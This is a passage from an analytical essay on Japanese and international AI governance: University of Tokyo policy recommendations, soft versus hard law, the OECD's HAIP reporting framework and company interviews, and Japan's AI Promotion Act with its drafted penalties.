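3. teach people to use and govern AI;
4. support forums where governments, companies, researchers and citizens can respond quickly to new developments.

The more detailed recommendations include a certificate for organisations that share information about accidents and a system for investigating accidents. Where a person supervises an AI's decisions, the AI should work slowly enough for the person to follow. An addendum on generative AI warns that models may learn from text written by other models, which would entrench errors and biases.

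The Institute for Future Initiatives wrote the second recommendation, *Towards Responsible AI Deployment*, for the Hiroshima AI Process and published it in September 2023. It grew out of discussions between Ema and three outside experts: Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN and Naonori Kato of the Next Generation Fundamental Policy Research Institute. They also took comments from industry, academia and government, including at an online meeting on 3 August.

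The four experts adapted a table from the literature on soft law to sort rules by who makes them and whether the state enforces them.

| Who makes the rule | The state enforces it | The state does not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislation, some guidelines | Guidelines, administrative guidance |
| Industry | Mandatory standards backed by law | Industry guidelines and standards, company policies |
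| Others, such as civil groups and academia | Customary law | Markets, investment, morals, norms, academic standards, customs, reputation |

The Code of Conduct and the AI Guidelines for Business belong in the top right cell. The experts add that even unenforceable government guidelines strongly influence companies in Japan. This may be less true of foreign developers, which depend less on good relations with Japanese ministries.

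Because there are so many kinds of rules, the experts put interoperability at the centre of their advice. By this they mean both shared technical standards, which let people compare AI systems across organisations and countries, and the interoperability between frameworks that Ema had called for in her working paper. The latter is looser than mutual recognition, in which one country formally accepts another's procedures. As an example, the experts cite the OECD's item-by-item comparison of several bodies' standards with the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe method for assessing risks to human rights. A company could use such a comparison to see which requirements overlap and avoid doing the same work twice. It would still have to meet all the requirements, and the experts accept that a service crossing borders must comply with some country's law.

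### Who owes what to whom?

The most original part of the September recommendation maps the duties between the parties to an AI service. The hiring software from the Risk Chain Model is a useful test of this map, because that analysis gave job applicants no role. Suppose several firms now share the work and the service uses a large language model.

| Role on the map | In this example | Owes a duty to | Main duties |
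|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Maker of the language model | Trainer, provider | Disclose information to a reasonable extent; deter inappropriate inputs and outputs |
| Data provider | Agency that supplies past applications | Developer, trainer | Assure the quality of the data |
| AI trainer | Start-up that adapts the model to hiring | Data provider, AI provider | Pay fairly and handle personal data and copyright properly; disclose information to the provider |
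| AI provider | Software firm that sells the service | Employer, recruiter | Disclose information; explain suitable conditions of use and updates |
| AI user (organisation) | Employer | Recruiter, public | Give recruiters guidelines and deal with problems; prevent misuse |
| AI user (individual) | Recruiter | Public | Use the service properly |
| Public institutions | Ministries and regulators | Public | Watch the market, protect rights, provide a safety net, improve literacy |

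The service might, for example, give low scores to people with gaps in their careers, most of whom are women, because the agency's data came from firms that rarely hired such people. The agency should have checked the data, and the start-up should tell the software firm about any weakness it finds. The software firm should then warn the employer, which should instruct its recruiters to look again at these applications. If one party keeps quiet, the parties after it may not know about the problem.

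Contracts are supposed to ensure that the firms keep sharing information. The experts note that the developer or trainer is often a start-up and the provider a large corporation, so they want public institutions to check that the contracts are fair. They also expect providers to keep records and find the causes of accidents. Where nobody can estimate a risk well enough to insure it, they suggest public investigations. They would also consider a fund for victims where a useful service will predictably harm some people.

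On this map, the rejected applicant counts as a member of the "general public" whom a service affects indirectly. This improves on the Risk Chain Model example, because the employer and the recruiter now have a duty to her to use the software properly. But nobody has a specific duty to tell her that an AI scored her application, which she would need to know before she could ask anyone for compensation. Firms have transparency duties to each other and to users, while the public receives only general information from developers, trainers and providers.

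The G7 code has no equivalent of this map because it addresses only organisations that develop advanced AI. The December principles state that different actors have different responsibilities but do not specify them. The G7 texts also propose neither a victims' fund nor checks on contracts between large and small firms. Like the Tokyo recommendations, they call for technical standards, information about incidents, literacy and continuing consultation. The code also covers weapons, self-copying models, theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and watermarks, none of which the Institute for Future Initiatives discussed in September.

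These similarities are not evidence that the University of Tokyo influenced the G7. Most of the shared requests were already common in international discussions, and on 7 September G7 ministers had endorsed work on both a code for developers and principles for all actors. The people involved also overlapped. Matsuo, who chaired the AI Strategy Council from May 2023, and Toshiya Watanabe, who chaired METI's study group on the business guidelines, each commented on both recommendations.

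### Is soft law enough?

The September recommendation makes two arguments for going slowly with new legislation. Existing law often covers the problem, especially where AI only makes a familiar process more efficient. Strict rules can also keep small firms out of the market and leave it to a few large ones.

A study by Japan's Fair Trade Commission, cited in the March recommendation, gives the argument about existing law some support. It found that existing antitrust law could deal with many of the competition problems that pricing algorithms and other AI might cause. The argument is harder to apply where it is unclear how an old law fits a new service. The experts cite the Medical Practitioners Act, whose unclear application to AI services may hold back innovation. New legislation could help companies in that situation.

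The argument about small firms is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. But the experts offer no data on the size of the effect, and soft law can burden small firms too. If a large customer writes ten pages of voluntary guidelines into a contract, its start-up supplier has to comply with all of them. A law could instead exempt small firms or apply only to risky uses. Contracts, the experts' main tool for governing dealings between businesses, also depend on hard law, because they are worth little if the courts will not enforce them.

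The experts accepted that new laws may be necessary where it is unclear how existing law applies, where vulnerable people need protection, or where the size and frequency of a risk justify them. For entirely new kinds of systems that run without human intervention, they wanted a way to assess the risks beforehand in pilot tests. They also wanted any new rule to be open to quick revision.

Voluntary codes do little about the uncooperative firms that Ema had described in her working paper. At the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), one member made a more general argument for legislation. The member thought it unproductive to debate simply whether to have hard law, and argued that reasonable regulation of serious risks to human rights, security and democracy could help businesses by making their obligations predictable, although a law would not solve everything. Another member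 preferred soft law as far as possible.

The September recommendation fits the first of these views, but it does not specify how much harm, or how many companies ignoring a guideline, would justify a law. Without a threshold, a government can always decide to wait for more evidence. Soft law seems a reasonable start when the technology is new and the harms are small enough to correct, provided that customers and investors can see what companies are doing.

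### Precaution and the "AI threat"

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The September recommendation briefly addresses such fears. It notes that some people, "especially overseas", argue for applying the precautionary principle to AI, which would mean regulating before the risks are clear. It attributes this argument to worries about future unemployment and "the so-called AI threat". It responds that overly strict regulation of uncertain risks may keep firms out, inhibit innovation and produce monopolies.

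This is a reasonable answer on unemployment, because jobs disappear over months or years and a government can respond with training or benefits when it sees the effects. It is not really an answer to people who worry about extinction. They argue for acting early because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, whereas agile governance depends on being able to learn from errors. Rejecting precaution for the worst cases would require arguing that they are extremely unlikely or that early rules would not prevent them, and the passage contains neither argument.

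Both recommendations refer to future harms to "humanity and the environment", and the March text proposes that countries develop scenarios for them. But their examples are mostly harms that people already faced in 2023, such as false answers, bias, leaks of private data and disputes over copyright. The passage on precaution is a joint text, so it does not necessarily give Ema's personal estimate of existential risk.

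### From seven countries to the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres created a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members who served in a personal capacity. Ema was a member, as was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who also sat on the AI Strategy Council. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the body compared seven non-UN international initiatives on AI governance. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

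The body made seven main proposals:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a regular policy dialogue between governments and other groups;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network for training and expertise;
- a global fund for countries that lack computing power and skills;
- a framework for governing AI training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

It did not propose an agency with enforcement powers, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Like the Hiroshima approach, the proposals rely on shared knowledge and discussion, but they would include many more countries and provide money for the poorer ones.

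One remark in the November 2023 minutes of AI戦略会議 is very probably Ema's, because the speaker mentioned taking part in the UN discussions and Kitano was absent that day. The speaker observed that the Hiroshima AI Process and Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with highly advanced, high-risk AI, while Japan's business guidelines and the UN covered a broader range. Some approaches start from risk, others from rights or the context of use. The speaker wanted Japan to be clear about which technology each discussion concerned, and to keep its domestic rules consistent with what it argued for abroad.

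### Cultural diversity and the views of laypeople

The two Tokyo recommendations treat cultural difference as a reason for countries to keep different rules. The September text gives fairness as an example. Depending on the field and the society, people may care most about differences of race, gender, age, education or lifestyle. They may also define fairness differently. "Individual fairness" requires an AI to treat similar people alike, whatever group they belong to, while "group fairness" compares results across groups such as men and women. Hiring software can meet one standard and fail the other, so a developer cannot settle the matter for every country by technical means.

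A government that does not want to protect a minority could easily use respect for culture as an excuse. The recommendations are meant to prevent this by making human rights and democratic values a minimum for everyone. That helps with extreme cases, but two democracies can still disagree about what a right to privacy or equal treatment requires of a particular AI system.

In her slides *AIガバナンスのPrinciples and Practices* ("Principles and practices of AI governance"), Ema asks both who writes AI principles and what they contain. She lists diversity and inclusion as part of the method and says the global South needs attention. She also argues that when technology moves fast, people no longer agree on principles before putting them into practice, but do both at once. If so, people outside the expert committees need a say while the rules are still changing.

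*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025), which Ema wrote with seven co-authors, starts from the observation that experts dominate policy debates on generative AI, although laypeople have to adapt to it. In July and August 2024, the team held dialogues with laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany on the future role of generative AI in society, and then compared the results across countries. The sessions lasted either six hours or three and a half hours.

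Participants in a dialogue of several hours can raise concerns the researchers did not expect and change their minds after hearing other people, which is an advantage over the fixed answers of the 2015 survey. People willing to spend half a day discussing AI are probably more interested in it than most people, so the results are not estimates of public opinion in Nigeria, Japan or Germany.

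## Company reporting, AI safety institutes and Japan's AI law, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows a voluntary code unless the company shows them. In February 2025 the OECD opened the reporting framework for the G7's Code of Conduct. Organisations fill in a questionnaire to describe publicly how they follow the code. Ema interviewed companies that had answered, wrote a handbook for others and proposed changes to the framework. In 2025 and 2026 Japan also passed an AI law without penalties and then began drafting penalties.

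### What companies report

The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven areas:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and keeping information secure;
3. publishing information about advanced AI systems;
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
6. research and investment in safety;
7. benefits for people and the world.

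Participation is voluntary, and organisations answer in as much detail as they like. The OECD publishes the answers under each organisation's name and states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Seventeen organisations helped shape the framework, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and several of these companies later reported under it. By the end of April 2025 the OECD had received reports from 19 organisations in seven countries, including Google and a preparatory school in South Korea.

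### Interviews with eleven companies

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes interviews with 11 of those 19 organisations (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process). Fumiko Kudo works at the University of Osaka, and Toshiya Jitsuzumi had contributed to the University of Tokyo's 2023 recommendation. Seven of the companies were Japanese: KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten. The other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google.

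The researchers interviewed each company online for 30 to 45 minutes in April and May 2025. They usually spoke to the one or two people who had drafted the company's answers, and promised them anonymity. On 3 June, most of the interviewees met at the University of Tokyo with officials, academics and staff of Japan's AI safety institute to discuss the findings.

Companies turned out to be writing for five different audiences.

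| Audience | Who they are | What the company hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The G7, the OECD and their partners | Visibility and alignment with international norms |
| Policy makers | Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence on future rules |
| Business partners | Corporate clients and outside developers | Clear contracts and clear responsibility for risks |
| The public | Shareholders, citizens, students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
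| Internal teams | Employees | A shared understanding of AI governance |

Many interviewees also saw benefits inside the company, because legal, technical and other departments had to agree on who was responsible for what in order to answer the questions. Some companies only had to rearrange what they had already published, while others collected new information. Several Japanese firms found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed.

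Many interviewees found some questions unclear. They did not know whether to describe a particular AI model or the whole company's policies, and companies that both develop and use AI did not know which role to answer for. Firms that sell to other firms had documents ready for clients but little practice in explaining themselves to consumers. The reports therefore varied in length, from about 10 pages to about 60. Some interviewees also found the vagueness useful, because a loose definition of "advanced AI systems" could cover small models and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

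The researchers had drawn up evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, which they presented at the June meeting. Some participants objected strongly. In their paper, Ema and colleagues argue against simple rankings and describe a report as a "credit for transparency efforts". They make proposals to three groups:

- Reporting organisations should state at the start which audience they are writing for. The researchers planned to add writing advice for each audience and a glossary, because companies use words such as "safety" and "quality" in different senses.
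- The OECD and the G7 governments should remove overlapping questions and make the framework better known, for example with a logo for participants, sessions for investors and an annual summit in Hiroshima.
- Auditors, rating agencies and journalists should avoid superficial scores.

The study is good evidence of why these companies reported and what they found difficult, but much weaker evidence of how outsiders should judge the reports. The interviewees all worked for companies that had chosen to take part and might be embarrassed by a ranking. The researchers did not interview the reports' readers or companies that had decided against reporting, and most of the eight participants they could not reach were small organisations. Some interviews ended before covering all the questions. In others, several companies shared a session, which may have made people less frank.

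### Ranking, comparing and checking

The paper's main argument against ranking companies is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Suppose a newspaper gave companies a point for every safety practice they reported. A company could rise in the ranking by writing more policies, while a rival that admitted gaps in its testing would fall. A company that disliked its position could also stop reporting. These are good reasons not to publish a crude league table, but readers may still need some way to compare companies.

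Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote *The HAIP Reporting Framework* for two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, received 110 survey responses, and interviewed developers, AI users and civil society groups. They recruited respondents through channels such as LinkedIn and mailing lists, so the survey does not represent the whole field, but it included people who had not filed a report.

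They found the reports hard to compare and verify. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on a specific model and ten mixed the two. Most did not clearly separate what they had done from what they planned to do. The organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or results. The questions were part of the problem, since many covered only whether an organisation did something. Some large developers under close public scrutiny gave less detail than others and relied on documents they had published elsewhere.

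So companies were already managing their image without a ranking. Bogen and colleagues also point out that if outsiders cannot compare companies' practices, a careful company gains little reputation from being careful. They recommend some quantitative measures and filters by company size and role. They also recommend that reports state which parts an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when the check was done, and what it found.

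None of this requires an overall score. Ema and colleagues also call verification a "fundamental prerequisite", but suggest handling external audits outside the reporting framework. The American recommendation seems better here, because a short note about an existing audit would take a company little effort and would let a client see which claims rest only on the company's word.

The Brookings assessment has its own possible conflicts of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon make unrestricted donations to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. The assessment is still fairly critical of the reports, including those from large companies.

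### What safety institutes could do

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that develops and shares methods for testing AI systems. On 18 July 2025, at a side event to a meeting of the institutes' international network in Vancouver, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, proposed three ways to keep reports honest:

- Safety institutes, the OECD and the United Nations would help companies to write accurate reports, with advice both before and after publication.
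- Regulators and courts would prohibit "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".
- Journalists, researchers, civil society and the market would detect and deter false claims.

The second proposal adds hard law to a voluntary system. A company could still choose not to report, but it could face legal consequences for a false report. American consumer protection law, which uses the same phrase about deceptive practices, works in roughly this way.

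A court can only act on a statement specific enough to be false. "We test our models for serious risks" is very hard to disprove, and companies afraid of lawsuits may prefer such vague statements. Journalists and researchers can compare a report with public information but usually cannot look inside the company. Legal action and public scrutiny would work much better if reports contained the dates, results and audit details that Bogen and colleagues found missing.

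In the slides, safety institutes have a supporting role. They would collect good examples, provide templates and tutorials, and hold advisory sessions, which would be especially useful to small firms. Japan's institute had already published a guide to red-teaming, and Ema and her colleagues suggested that it extend this work to report writing. They identified technical content in five of the questionnaire's seven areas, such as testing models in isolated environments and protecting their weights.

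The slides list Ema under both the University of Tokyo and Japan's AISI, the institute she was proposing this work for. Japan launched its institute in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, and its executive director, Akiko Murakami, describes it mainly as a hub for information on AI safety. An institute that helps a company write its report is badly placed to accuse that company later of misleading people, so it makes sense to leave enforcement to regulators and courts.

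### A handbook and a second version

The advice that Ema and her colleagues had promised companies appeared on 27 November 2025. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)*, explain the framework to executives and then take the responsible staff through six steps:

1. set up a team with a coordinator;
2. collect existing documents and decide what the report will cover;
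3. plan meetings and approvals;
4. reach agreement inside the organisation;
5. submit the report to the OECD;
6. update it every year.

The handbook advises companies to make clear whether they are describing a model, a service or the whole organisation, and to mark each measure as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented. Following this advice would correct one of the main faults that Bogen and colleagues described two months later. The handbook repeats that reports are not for ranking companies, and that readers value an admission of unfinished work as a sign of honesty.

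A worksheet offers example answers that the researchers generalised from real reports. These make reporting easier for small firms but could also make reports sound alike. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* records a KDDI manager's explanation, at the launch event, that the company had inserted its name into each question and used tools such as ChatGPT to draft answers from public information. Staff then checked and adjusted the drafts. Such a report is convenient for readers but may tell them little that the company had not already published.

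Ema said at the event that a transparency report is one of the conditions for trust but does not create it by itself. Satoshi Kurihara, the president of JSAI, said nobody can guarantee that the company that ends up dominating AI will obey the rules. Ema replied that the greatest value of a voluntary community is that it brings together people who choose to engage and support one another. Her answer fits the companies at the event, but Kurihara was worried about companies that might not cooperate.

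By this time Ema was promoting the framework as well as studying it. The representative of the AI company ABEJA said her invitation was a key reason for taking part. She was also presented at the event as a director of the Japan Deep Learning Association, one of the organisers.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several features of the new version and of the OECD's current website resemble what Ema and her colleagues had asked for.

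| Proposal by Ema and colleagues | What the OECD now offers |
|---|---|
| A more structured questionnaire with less overlap | A simpler and more structured form, especially for small and medium-sized firms |
| Different questions for developers and service providers | Questions that depend on whether an organisation develops models, develops applications or deploys AI |
| Searchable reports and a record of earlier versions | A list that readers can search by keyword, country and period, with many 2025 reports beside their successors |
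| A logo for participants | Recognition under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is not an endorsement |

Their proposals match the changes but may not have caused them. Microsoft's contributors to the handbook had suggested the same three roles, Bogen and colleagues had also recommended separate guidance for different roles, and the OECD had its own feedback from the pilot. Version 2.0 also covers AI agents and links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The main changes the OECD announced do not include a way to show which claims an auditor has checked.

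At the end of November 2026 the OECD's list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 published since 2 October 2026. Sixteen organisations appear in both years, so the reports come from about 44 organisations, up from the first 19. But only about 20 of the more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use version 2.0 had a new report on the list. Ten of the 35 new reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, and eight came from Japan.

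### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) gives two reasons for the Act in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について*: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were uneasy about the technology. The Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, headed by the prime minister and including all ministers, and requires a national AI plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty if they refuse.

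In February 2024, a team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a stricter bill, with notification and reporting duties for developers of advanced AI. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, thinks the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism that Japan's laws were inadequate, and was less concerned with reducing domestic risks. Ichikawa also warns that voluntary guidelines often fail to reach small firms.

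Ema said at the November 2025 event that the Act emphasizes transparency and accountability, and that a report under the Hiroshima framework does not count as compliance with it. Preparing one could still help a company work out what information it might have to disclose.

The handbook states, imprecisely, that Article 13 and related provisions make businesses responsible for transparency and accountability. Ichikawa's outline lists Article 13 among the measures the government must take, such as writing guidelines, and puts the responsibilities of businesses and others in Articles 4 to 10.

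KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (October 2026) summarises a review of the Act by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. They hold that Japanese companies take non-binding guidelines seriously, a view also found in the University of Tokyo's 2023 recommendation. Personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act, although small firms did not catch up with large ones. Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare but severe events.

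### Drafting penalties

The government was soon working on this weakness. On 11 November 2026 a working group under its AI strategy panel considered a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of capability to take safety measures and report to the state, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, from the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The government could then make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties.

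A week later the group narrowed the scope to AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks. According to the same site's *AI法見直しの骨子案*, the duties would extend to foreign providers, and penalties would apply only to those that failed to report or disobeyed an order.

The panel presented its outline of the bill on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and that the government wanted to finalise it and submit it to parliament. *日本拟修改人工智能法*, published by the Chinese site IT之家 (2026) and citing the Kyodo news agency, added that companies would have to report serious accidents and that the bill was also a response to the danger of AI getting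 out of control. As recently as June 2025, Ichikawa had written that there was almost no discussion in Japan of strong advance regulation across sectors.

OpenAI and Anthropic both file voluntary reports with the OECD, but these reports do not give the Japanese government the power to demand information or order a company to change what it does. The amendment would give it both powers. It would also distinguish companies that may follow guidelines from companies that must obey a law, a distinction the University of Tokyo's 2023 recommendation did not make. The amendment's effect would depend heavily on whether officials have the expertise to recognise inadequate safety measures and can enforce an order against a company based abroad.

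Ema was a member of the AI strategy panel in April 2026, according to the minutes of its fourth meeting. The amendment is a collective proposal, so her membership is not evidence that she supports it.

Neither the Act nor the outlined amendment settles who pays when an AI agent causes a loss. A separate government panel of 12 experts began discussing this on 24 November 2026, Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*. If an agent buys the wrong product or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. The 2023 recommendation mapped the duties between these parties but relied mainly on contracts to enforce them. The new panel, chaired by Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, aims to report as early as June 2027.
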